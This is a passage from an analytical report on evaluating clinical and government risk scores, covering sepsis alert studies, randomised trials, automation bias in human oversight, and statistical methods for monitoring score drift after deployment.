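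The unadjusted death rate fell at all 19 hospitals after they adopted the score, so the result didn't depend on one or two exceptional sites. The size of the fall is less certain at the hospitals that joined last. The analysis counted missing outcomes as good ones, and follow-up seems to have ended with the study in February 2019. Some patients with alerts in the final month may have died afterwards and still been counted as survivors. Only about 1,000 of the 15,487 stays are likely to fall in that month, too few to explain most of the benefit.

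A more serious problem is that nobody knows what caused the improvement. Escobar found no clinically significant differences in the treatments patients received or in how staff measured vital signs, and says that a wider change in the hospitals' culture could be responsible. Patients who never reached the alert threshold provide a partial check. Their death rate hardly changed, which suggests that the benefit was specific to patients with alerts. But they also had 6% fewer admissions to intensive care, which is hard to attribute to the alerts because these patients had none. They left hospital very slightly later, possibly because the alerts drew staff away from them.

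The study evaluates the whole programme, including the remote nurses and the staff training. A hospital that bought the model and sent its alerts straight to busy ward nurses would have little reason to expect the same result. Escobar acknowledges that many hospitals could not afford the remote team, whose cost Kaiser spread over 21 sites.

### The TREWS study and its comparison group

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis score developed at Johns Hopkins University. Clinicians are meant to open each alert and confirm or dismiss it. In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues published a study of TREWS at five hospitals. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality among patients with sepsis was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when the alert was not confirmed in that time.

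The study compares patients whose clinicians responded quickly to a TREWS alert with patients whose clinicians did not. Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it doesn't compare care with TREWS to care without it. A slow response may also be a sign of an overstretched team. The next table uses invented numbers to show how misleading the comparison could be if the alert had no effect on survival.

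| Shift | Confirmed within three hours | Died | Not confirmed in time | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Overstretched | 400 | 64 (16%) | 600 | 96 (16%) |
| Total | 1,300 | 154 (11.8%) | 700 | 106 (15.1%) |

Within each kind of shift, a quick confirmation makes no difference to the risk of death. Across all shifts combined, patients with quick confirmations are 22% less likely to die, but only because more of them were on well-staffed shifts.

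The bias could also hide a real benefit if clinicians respond fastest to patients who look very ill, because the quick group would then contain more people who were likely to die. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences between the groups, but the records may not show how busy a ward was.

Critics who had co-founded a company in the same field cited data from more than 650,000 patient encounters at two other health systems to argue that differences in the general quality of care could have severely biased the result. The TREWS team replied that this argument relied on unrealistic assumptions about how clinicians behave. Both sides had an interest in the answer. A trial that showed alerts on some wards and hid them on others could resolve the dispute, but more analysis of the same records is unlikely to do so.

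Later writers have sometimes overlooked the distinction. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the TREWS study a "trial" that "showed reduced sepsis mortality" and contrasts it with the poor results of Epic's first sepsis model. The TREWS study can't show how many patients would have died without the tool, though TREWS may well be better than Epic's model.

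### What randomised trials of alerts have found

The most encouraging recent trial randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. It tested a score that uses nurses' records to detect deterioration, partly because nurses check more often on patients who worry them and write more about them. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the score and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. Stays were also shorter, but unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter. Some transfers may have saved lives, but they also used beds that other patients could have needed.

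The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia, published in *JAMA* in December 2024, used a stepped-wedge design on 45 wards with about 60,000 patients. It tested a simple rule instead of a machine-learning model. According to Critical Care Reviews, the alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state) within 12 hours. On the comparison wards, the same rule ran in the background, but staff didn't see the alerts. The researchers could therefore identify the same kind of patient in both groups, which the TREWS study couldn't do.

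After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the visible alerts. But the trial also recorded more emergency resuscitation calls, more patients starting dialysis and more *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can bring on. A hospital that counted only deaths would have missed these possible harms.

Other results are less positive. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of emergency patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. Faster care may not save lives, however. An earlier American trial that Escobar discusses sent deterioration alerts to a rapid-response team for some patients and hid them for others. Stays were shorter when the team received the alerts, but deaths and admissions to intensive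 care did not change. Reviewers who pooled randomised trials of sepsis screening found no significant difference in any outcome, though the evidence was too weak to rule out a benefit.

An alert may also do serious harm. In 2021 F. Perry Wilson and colleagues reported a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, among 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. Overall, the alerts made no difference to whether patients got worse, needed dialysis or died. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. The researchers could not explain this, and a result from two of six hospitals may be partly due to chance. The alerts only notified doctors of a change that blood tests had already shown, rather than predicting one, and most people would have assumed they were harmless.

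Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* raises the more basic objection that hospital doctors should already be able to tell which patients are seriously ill. Comparing wards where alerts are shown with wards where they are hidden tests this directly, because showing the alerts will change little if doctors already recognise these patients.

Published trials may also overstate the benefits of AI. Of 84 randomised trials of clinical AI from 2018 to mid-2023, 82% reported a positive main result. More than half measured outcomes such as diagnostic accuracy rather than patients' health, and most took place at a single centre. Researchers and journals are also less interested in publishing trials that found no effect.

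### Whether trials are too slow

Many risk scores stay in use long enough for a trial to finish, despite the common objection that a trial takes years and the vendor will have replaced the model by then. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model seven years after its release. Kaiser built its model on records from 2010 to 2013 and was still introducing it in January 2019.

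Randomising also does not have to delay a launch. Kaiser took almost two and a half years to reach its last hospital because it had few training teams, and choosing the order of all 19 hospitals by lottery would have added no time. The lottery would have been less convenient for managers, since neighbouring hospitals might not have started together.

Much of a trial is spent waiting for outcomes, so an organisation can shorten it by choosing outcomes that arrive sooner. Kaiser's researchers had planned to count deaths within 90 days, but switched to 30 days when managers asked for an early answer. A hospital that randomises patients individually needs only about 1,100 with sepsis to detect a rise like the one in Thailand, where the share treated within an hour went from 60% to 68%. A welfare office can find out within weeks whether a score increases investigations. These early measures are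 good at showing that a score changes nothing or gives staff too much work, but they are weaker evidence that people are better off.

If a model changes every few months, the organisation can test its policy of using the score, rather than testing a single version. It could keep a random 10% of cases on the old process indefinitely and record which version scored each of the others, so that the comparison continues through every update. The overall result is an average across versions, so several good updates could mask a bad one, but a sudden change in the results after an update would give staff a reason to investigate.

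Comparing a new version with the old one can be quicker still, because the two usually agree on most cases. Suppose the office runs both versions on 10,000 applications and they disagree on whether to flag 500 of them. It can use a lottery to decide which version to follow for those 500 and compare only their outcomes, since the choice of version doesn't affect whether the others are flagged.

Some organisations try to manage fast-changing tools through staged release alone. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes how Recidiviz, a non-profit that makes software for prisons and probation services, introduces a tool that writes up meetings. Use of the tool is limited to 20 meetings a week at first, then 50, then 200, and then the limit is removed. Reviewers check every output in the first two phases and at least 10% in the third. The tool moves to the next phase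 only if error rates are low enough, and it goes back a phase if errors rise for a sustained period.

This works without a comparison group because a reviewer can check a written note against what people said at the meeting. Reviewers can't check a risk score that way on the day it appears, because the outcome hasn't happened yet or hasn't been investigated. A staged release can still reveal broken data feeds and excessive workloads, but finding out whether the score helps requires comparing cases handled with it and without it.

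The objection is strongest for small organisations and rare harms. A hospital with 30 sepsis cases a month would need about three years to reach the 1,100 in the antibiotics example, and far longer to detect a difference in deaths. It could join other hospitals that use the same score and draw lots to decide which of them start first. If it can't, it could rely on a trial from similar hospitals, provided it copies the staffing and response process as well as the software.

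## Whether staff catch wrong scores

Organisations that adopt a score without a trial often rely on the employee who makes the final decision to notice when the score is wrong. The EU's AI Act and the American memo on federal agencies both require human oversight of high-risk uses. How much this oversight protects people depends on how often staff reject wrong scores and how often they reject correct ones.

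### A technical fault in Allegheny County

The best field evidence comes from an accident involving a risk score that Allegheny County introduced at its child welfare hotline in August 2016. The tool scores each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the county will remove a child from home or receive another report. A call screener then decides whether to send an investigator. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

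The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so screeners had seen wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 reports to recalculate the scores and compare them with screeners' decisions. Screeners investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake.

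Staff did better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families they visited in this band, investigators then opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others.

Screeners were therefore a partial safeguard. They still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases, although nobody knows how many they would have investigated without the label. Most of the errors were also small, and a "correct" score in this study is only what the model would have produced without the fault. The screeners could notice missing data because they could see the true records in another system. They would have had less evidence of a mistake if the data were right and the model had misjudged the family.

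### Racial gaps with and without screeners

A second team studied how screeners' decisions affected racial gaps. After the county supplied corrected data, the team repeated its analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the share of children whose cases were open to a screener's discretion and went to an investigator.

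| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Screeners kept the gap much smaller than it would have been under the tool alone. But the gap was almost the same as before the tool was introduced, so the fairness of the county's actual decisions changed little. Under the hypothetical tool-only policy, the county would also investigate every high-scoring child, 58% of the total, which is more than screeners investigated. A stricter cut-off might have produced a different gap.

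The corrected data also reversed the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than screeners using it. Accuracy was 51.0% for the tool and 46.5% for the screeners in the first analysis, and 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the screeners in the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is more accurate.

### Experiments with scores and wrong advice

Controlled experiments give a less favourable picture. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited members of the public online. They asked 1,156 people to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss trial or be rearrested, and 732 to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. Each person judged 40 real cases. The researchers marked each estimate with a formula that gives 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for the worst possible one:

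mark = 1 − (predicted chance − outcome)²

| What participants saw | Average mark, defendants | Average mark, loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The score, after making their own estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The score, then the true outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| (Score alone, no person) | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People predicted better with the score than without it, but worse than the score alone, so their changes to it made predictions worse on average. In nine of the ten combinations of task and display, they relied on the score no more when it was good than when it was bad. Explaining each score did not improve their estimates. When the score was higher than people's usual estimate, participants moved about half of the way towards it for Black defendants and 12% of the way for White defendants. Having participants make their own estimate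 first cut this difference by about four-fifths.

These participants had little to contribute, though. About 32% of the defendants missed trial or were rearrested, so answering "30%" every time would have earned about 0.78, more than participants earned without the risk score.

Even an accurate score can change decisions in unwanted ways. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports a later experiment with 2,140 members of the public. The score improved predictions but also made participants more cautious about risk. This shift cut government aid by 8.3% in the loans task and widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9% in the pretrial task.

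Experienced clinicians are less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still sometimes do. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

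Training did not stop wrong AI advice from affecting doctors' reasoning in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received wrong advice from a chatbot in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice had no planted errors (confidence interval 8 to 20). Both groups received advice, so the trial can't show whether the doctors given wrong advice would have done better with none.

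The most useful experiment for measuring oversight recorded doctors' answers before they saw the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors questions about skin disease, then showed them a chatbot's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. Doctors who were wrong at first switched to a right answer from the chatbot 64.3% of the time. Doctors who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice 64.6% of the time. They kept it 92% of the time when they judged that no source supported the wrong advice, but only 35% of the time when they thought at least one did. Giving staff a convincing reason for a wrong score may therefore do more harm than giving them no reason.

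### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads screeners to make errors of omission, such as closing a dangerous case because the score is low, and errors of commission, such as sending an investigator to a safe family because the score is high.

Staff let wrong scores stand partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Accuracy can make the problem worse, because people who check a very reliable tool will rarely find a mistake. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025),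 David Bates of Harvard University raised the concern that people will watch AI less closely as it improves.

Alert fatigue leads to the opposite mistake, ignoring a correct warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that dismissing alerts becomes a habit after many false ones. Clinicians override more than 90% of medication alerts in some hospitals. The habit is understandable when most alerts are false, as about seven in eight were with Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan.

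Staff seem to pay less attention to alerts when they receive many of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. Busier wards may produce both more alerts and more tired nurses, so the study doesn't prove that the number of alerts caused the difference. Timing also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason.

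### Why field and laboratory results differ

Much of the difference comes from what the person knows besides the score. Allegheny's screeners had the call and the family's full records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Green and Chen's participants had only a short profile, and the model had already used almost everything in it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across 13 studies, with much weaker or no evidence of automation bias when experts did a task from their own job. The advantage may not last in Allegheny, since screeners hired after the launch have never worked without a score.

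Experiments also contain far more errors than a good tool makes. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and half of the Pakistani cases. In a trial of AI for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those pathologists adopted its error to the patient's detriment. That is 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of those where the AI was wrong. The same behaviour can look harmless or alarming depending on the denominator. The doctors in Chanda's study gave up a right answer after wrong advice 17 times, which is 2% of all decisions and 35% of those where it could have happened.

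The effect of time pressure is less clear. In an experiment with pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants abandoned a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice in about 7% of assessments. The experiment found no increase in how often this happened under time pressure, perhaps because there were too few cases to detect one, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger.

People who expect to answer for their decisions tend to show less automation bias, according to research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. But if staff must justify only their disagreements with a score, following it becomes the safer choice for them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, which is consistent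 with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if they followed the recommendation. A supervisor could reduce the pressure to agree by also asking staff for reasons in a random sample of cases where they followed the score.

Staff often never learn the outcome, especially when they close a case. But in Green and Chen's experiments, telling participants the outcomes made their predictions less accurate. After seeing whether a defendant had been rearrested, many began to predict a 0% or 100% chance of rearrest. A monthly summary of how many overrides proved right might work better than news of single cases, though these experiments did not test one.

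### Whether human oversight excuses flawed tools

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and argues that rules requiring human oversight do harm in two ways. They depend on people for oversight that most research suggests people can't reliably provide. They also make a poor tool seem acceptable, and shift the blame for its errors from the managers who bought it to the staff who use it.

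Green cites a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score predicting reoffending at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score has no purpose unless it changes some sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to justify changing them. In another case, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, despite having said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

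*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the best evidence for a more hopeful view. It reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county's child protection service, where teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. The teams could consult a risk score for a random set of families in the sample of 4,681. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall. They did not simply follow the score, and investigations of high-scoring children did not rise. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score led them to focus on facts it did not contain, such as recent changes in the family.

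Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the score alone would have, but the trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone. The trial didn't measure how often staff caught wrong scores. It is part of a research programme led by people who develop such tools. The teams had advantages that many offices lack, including a group discussion, information the model didn't have and the freedom to ignore the score.

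*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding the AI's uncertain predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice but led clinicians to miss more true cases.

Green accepts that better design may improve oversight, and proposes that agencies show evidence that the oversight works and win public approval before they use a tool. The Colorado trial is evidence of this kind. An organisation that has tested neither its score nor its staff has none, so Green's criticism fully applies to it. Green also argues that even perfect oversight can't justify a tool whose purpose is unjust, an objection that can't be resolved by testing accuracy.

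### What to measure

The override rate, the share of flags that staff reject, is easy to collect but can be misread. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reason, given 283 times, was that they would repeat the measurement, which is a sensible response to the alert. Software should record the reason for each override and what the person did next.

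Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with a tool as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its output. But staff can meet a target for disagreement by rejecting flags at random. In this invented example, two offices each receive 1,000 flags, of which 300 are correct, and each office rejects 40% of its flags.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags accepted | 600 | 600 |
| True cases among them | 270 (45%) | 180 (30%) |
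| Flags rejected | 400 | 400 |
| True cases among them | 30 (7.5%) | 120 (30%) |

Staff in office B are right in 70% of their rejections, but they would do equally well by rejecting flags at random, because 70% of all the flags are wrong. Staff in office A can tell good flags from bad ones. To find out which office it resembles, an organisation has to investigate a random sample of rejected flags as thoroughly as accepted ones. A sample of 100 would contain about eight true cases in office A and 30 in office B, a difference too large to be chance.

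Organisations also need to make this comparison for unflagged cases, since staff may flag some that the score missed, and to make it separately for each group of people. Green cites evidence that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score, and a single override rate would hide this difference.

These figures show whether the final decisions are good, but not whether the score changed anyone's mind. For that, staff can record a first judgement before they see the score, at least in a random sample of cases. The organisation can then calculate the share of wrong scores that staff resist:

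resistance = cases where the person was right at first, the score was wrong and the person did not change their mind ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the score was wrong

The organisation should also calculate how often staff who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, since someone who ignores every score will resist all the bad advice. Both measures need a lot of data. Chanda's 736 decisions included only 48 in which a doctor was right at first and the advice was wrong, so the 64.6% figure has a confidence interval from 51% to 78%.

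An office that can't wait for so many cases could add closed cases with deliberately wrong scores to a practice queue. The errors should be about as rare as in live work, because staff who expect wrong scores will check more carefully than usual.

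## Monitoring a score after deployment

Staff who judge one case at a time can easily miss a gradual loss of accuracy. To notice it, someone has to add up results over many cases and compare them with those from the launch. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists changes in patients, clinical protocols and data quality among the causes of drift. Some show up within hours, and others only after months.

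### What to watch and how soon

| What to watch | Earliest useful signal | Faults it can reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Hours | A dead feed, a changed unit, a field that is suddenly blank | Whether the scores are still right |
| Scores and the share of cases flagged | Days | A jump in alerts, or one group getting far more flags than before | Whether the extra flags are correct |
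| Staff actions | Weeks | Alerts that nobody opens, a rising override rate | Whether staff are right to override |
| Outcomes | Months | Lost accuracy or calibration | Outcomes that staff prevented or never looked for |

Fast checks are crude but valuable. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, every value becomes 88 times larger. A check against the normal range would catch this the same morning, whereas a check on outcomes might take months.

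*Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare* adds user feedback and the quality of outcome labels to the things to monitor. It also distinguishes monitoring by the developer and the deploying organisation from periodic audits by an independent third party.

### Comparing inputs and tracking calibration

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of drift:

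- **Covariate shift:** the cases change, but their link to the outcome does not. For example, a hospital starts to admit older patients.
- **Label shift:** the outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter, but people who have it look the same as before.
- **Concept drift:** the same inputs now imply a different risk, for example because a new guideline has changed treatment.

Comparing inputs can reveal covariate shift without any outcome data. A common method is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of claimants were under 35 at launch and 48% are now, the gap at that age is eight percentage points. With 500 cases in each period, the largest gap must exceed about 8.6 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 in each, about 1.9 points is enough, so a large organisation will keep finding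 statistically significant differences that are too small to matter. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose a second test to check whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance set in advance.

That second test needs outcomes, and so does any reliable check for concept drift. The simplest way to track calibration is to divide the number of outcomes observed by the number predicted. If 1,000 patients have an average score of 20%, the hospital should see about 200 readmissions, and chance alone would rarely push the count outside 175 to 225. A count of 260 gives a ratio of 1.3, so the scores are too low. The hospital should repeat the calculation for each score band and each group of patients, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

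AUC is a poor substitute for checking calibration because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes work by Chi and colleagues (2022) in which calibration worsened while the model's ability to rank patients stayed fairly stable.

### Control charts and a worked CUSUM

A control chart plots a result over time, with limits that mark how far it should vary by chance. The basic version treats each week's result separately, so it is slow to detect a small but lasting decline. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small shortfalls and signals a decline when the total is too large to be chance.

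Suppose a benefits office investigates 50 flagged claims a week. At launch 30% of flags were correct, so it expects 15 correct flags a week, and it wants to know if the rate falls to 20%, or 10 a week. The chart uses the midpoint, 12.5, as its reference:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 12.5 − correct flags this week)

The office decides to investigate the score if the total reaches 10. In these invented results, the true rate drops to 20% after week 4.

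| Week | Correct flags out of 50 | 12.5 − correct flags | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 17 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 12 | +0.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 9 | +3.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 11 | +1.5 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 10 | +2.5 | 10.5 (alarm) |

No single week looks alarming, because even at a true rate of 30%, the office would see nine or fewer correct flags about one week in 25. But five poor weeks in a row push the total over the limit, and the point when it last rose above zero gives a rough date for the change. Because the total never goes below zero, good early results can't offset a later decline.

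With these settings, the chart would take about five weeks on average to detect the fall and would raise a false alarm less than once a decade. A basic control chart that raised an alarm after any week with six or fewer correct flags would take about ten weeks on average and raise a false alarm roughly every eight years. Lowering the CUSUM limit to 5 would cut the delay to two or three weeks but cause about one false alarm a year.

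The delay before an alarm starts only once investigators have finished their work, so a three-month investigation makes the alarm three months later. The office should also group claims by the week they were flagged, because simple cases close first and may not be typical.

### Why weekly significance tests raise false alarms

The office might instead run an ordinary significance test every week. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each test uses only that week's data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The chance grows more slowly if each test uses all the data since launch, because successive tests then share most of their data. It still reaches about 32% after 50 tests and keeps growing as long as the office keeps testing.

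Testing many inputs at once also produces false alarms. A hospital that ran a weekly test at the 5% significance level on each of the 66 inputs to Epic's sepsis model would get about three false alarms a week.

Sequentially valid tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The crudest approach is to divide 5% by 52 and test at about the 0.1% level each week, which makes real changes hard to detect. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) set the limits of a CUSUM more efficiently in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*. Their software simulates many runs in which nothing has changed, then sets the limit for each date so that only a planned share of runs has raised an alarm by then. In their simulations, false alarms exceeded the target when the hospital had little data from before monitoring began.

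Anytime-valid tests let the office look as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes. One version works like a series of fair bets that the score has got worse. The office starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 0.8 ÷ 0.7 (about 1.14) for every wrong flag and by 0.2 ÷ 0.3 (about 0.67) for every correct one. If 30% of flags are still correct, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.7 × (0.8 ÷ 0.7) + 0.3 × (0.2 ÷ 0.3) = 1

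The chance that a fair bet ever turns 1 into 20 is at most one in 20, so an alarm at 20 has a false alarm rate of no more than 5%, however long the office watches. If the true rate is 20% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 120 flags. A long stable period shrinks the stake almost to nothing, so a later decline takes much longer to detect. An office can reduce this problem by holding back part of its stake for bets that start on later dates. A CUSUM avoids the problem because it never falls below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

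For organisations that run many monitors at once, Dolin and colleagues point to related methods that limit the share of alarms that are false.

### Outcomes that staff have already changed

These outcome charts all assume that the recorded outcome shows whether the score was right. But when staff prevent the outcome, a correct score appears to exaggerate the risk, and a CUSUM can raise an alarm about a tool that is working well. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) found this effect in models that had triggered successful treatment, and that monitoring that accounted for it could avoid harmful retraining.

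Treatment can also hide real drift. In one set of simulations, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues varied how much clinicians trusted the score. At the highest level of trust, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a score above 50% and nearly no one below it. This treatment pattern substantially delayed detection when risk changed most among high-risk patients. Few of those patients went untreated, so the records held little evidence of the change.

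The simplest adjustment is to monitor only untreated patients, since treatment hasn't altered their outcomes. The 2022 paper shows that this is valid in two situations. In the first, treated and untreated patients with the same score and other recorded characteristics would have had the same risk without treatment. In the second, staff use information that isn't in the records, but the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose patients with a score of 30% have a 30% risk, but nurses spot and treat the sickest, leaving an untreated group with a 25% risk. If the true risk rises to 40% and the untreated group's risk rises to 35%, a chart of untreated patients still shows the ten-point increase. The chart would be misleading if nurses changed whom they treated at the same time. In a simulation of that worst case, the chance of detecting the drift fell by 30%.

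Another adjustment gives extra weight to patients whose treatment decision was unusual for someone like them. A patient who went untreated, when the chance of that was one in ten, counts as ten patients. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared such methods in simulations of a readmission score, where the treatment was a follow-up appointment within five days. A chart with no adjustment was the fastest to raise an alarm when risk changed for everyone, partly because appointments had already lowered the apparent positive predictive value, but it was among the slowest in some other cases.

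The most consistent method checked whether predictions had become overconfident in any of several groups chosen in advance. It needs no weights, but it can react to a small calibration error that was there from the start. The researchers also tried randomising appointments, with odds that favoured the recommended choice. This sped up detection when the risk had changed for patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the risk had changed for those without one. Randomising also removes the need to assume that the records contain everything that influenced staff.

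Some outcomes are fixed before anyone acts on the score, so acting on it can't change them. An investigation can't change whether a claimant's stated income was false on the day of the claim, so a fraud score suffers much less from this feedback than a readmission score does. Similarly, an ultrasound scan shows whether a patient already had heart disease when the software flagged them. The flag still influences who gets investigated or scanned, though, so the organisation also needs to audit a random sample of unflagged cases.

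| Remedy | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor untreated cases only | A clear record of who received treatment | Few high-risk cases remain if staff trust the score |
| Reweight by the chance of treatment | Good data on why staff treat | Fails if records omit a reason, or if similar cases always get the same decision |
| Use an outcome that treatment can't change | A fact that was fixed before the score | Often doesn't exist for predictions of future events |
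| Withhold scores from a random group | Enough cases, and ethical approval | Some people may lose a useful warning |

### Withholding scores from a random group

The fourth remedy is to hide the scores of a small random group from staff, who treat those people as they would have before the tool existed. This gives the cleanest comparison, because the organisation still calculates the scores and can check them against outcomes they did not influence. It can also retrain the model on the same cases.

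*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many people should be held out, meaning they don't receive a score. The group must be large enough to produce an accurate new model without leaving too many people unscored. The paper's example is a score that doctors use to decide which pregnant patients should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was about 10,300, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,300, but the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases differed by only eight (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size matters little.

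The paper's estimates imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the women without scores, and about 600 to 1,200 across the whole population if nobody had a score. These figures come from published summaries and synthetic data, so they illustrate the method and shouldn't guide decisions at an actual hospital.

A small organisation can't monitor a score well by withholding it from some cases for comparison. If an office handles 10,000 cases a year at a 2% base rate and withholds 5% of the scores, its comparison group will contain about ten true cases a year, far too few to detect anything but a very large drop in the score's performance.

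The ethical objection to withholding scores from a group of patients is that a doctor should use all the information available for each patient. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, add that patients who don't know they are in the group might reasonably expect a score. Asking for consent would respect their choice, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them could be less accurate for everyone else. Withholding scores from whole hospitals or districts would treat neighbours alike, but care would depend on where people live.

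Chislett and colleagues reply that every alternative also harms someone. If the organisation never updates the score, drift makes it worse for all patients. If it retrains on outcomes that treatment has changed, the new score may underestimate the risk of the people who most need help. Patients in the withheld group can still get every treatment. (Two of the authors also helped develop the method.)

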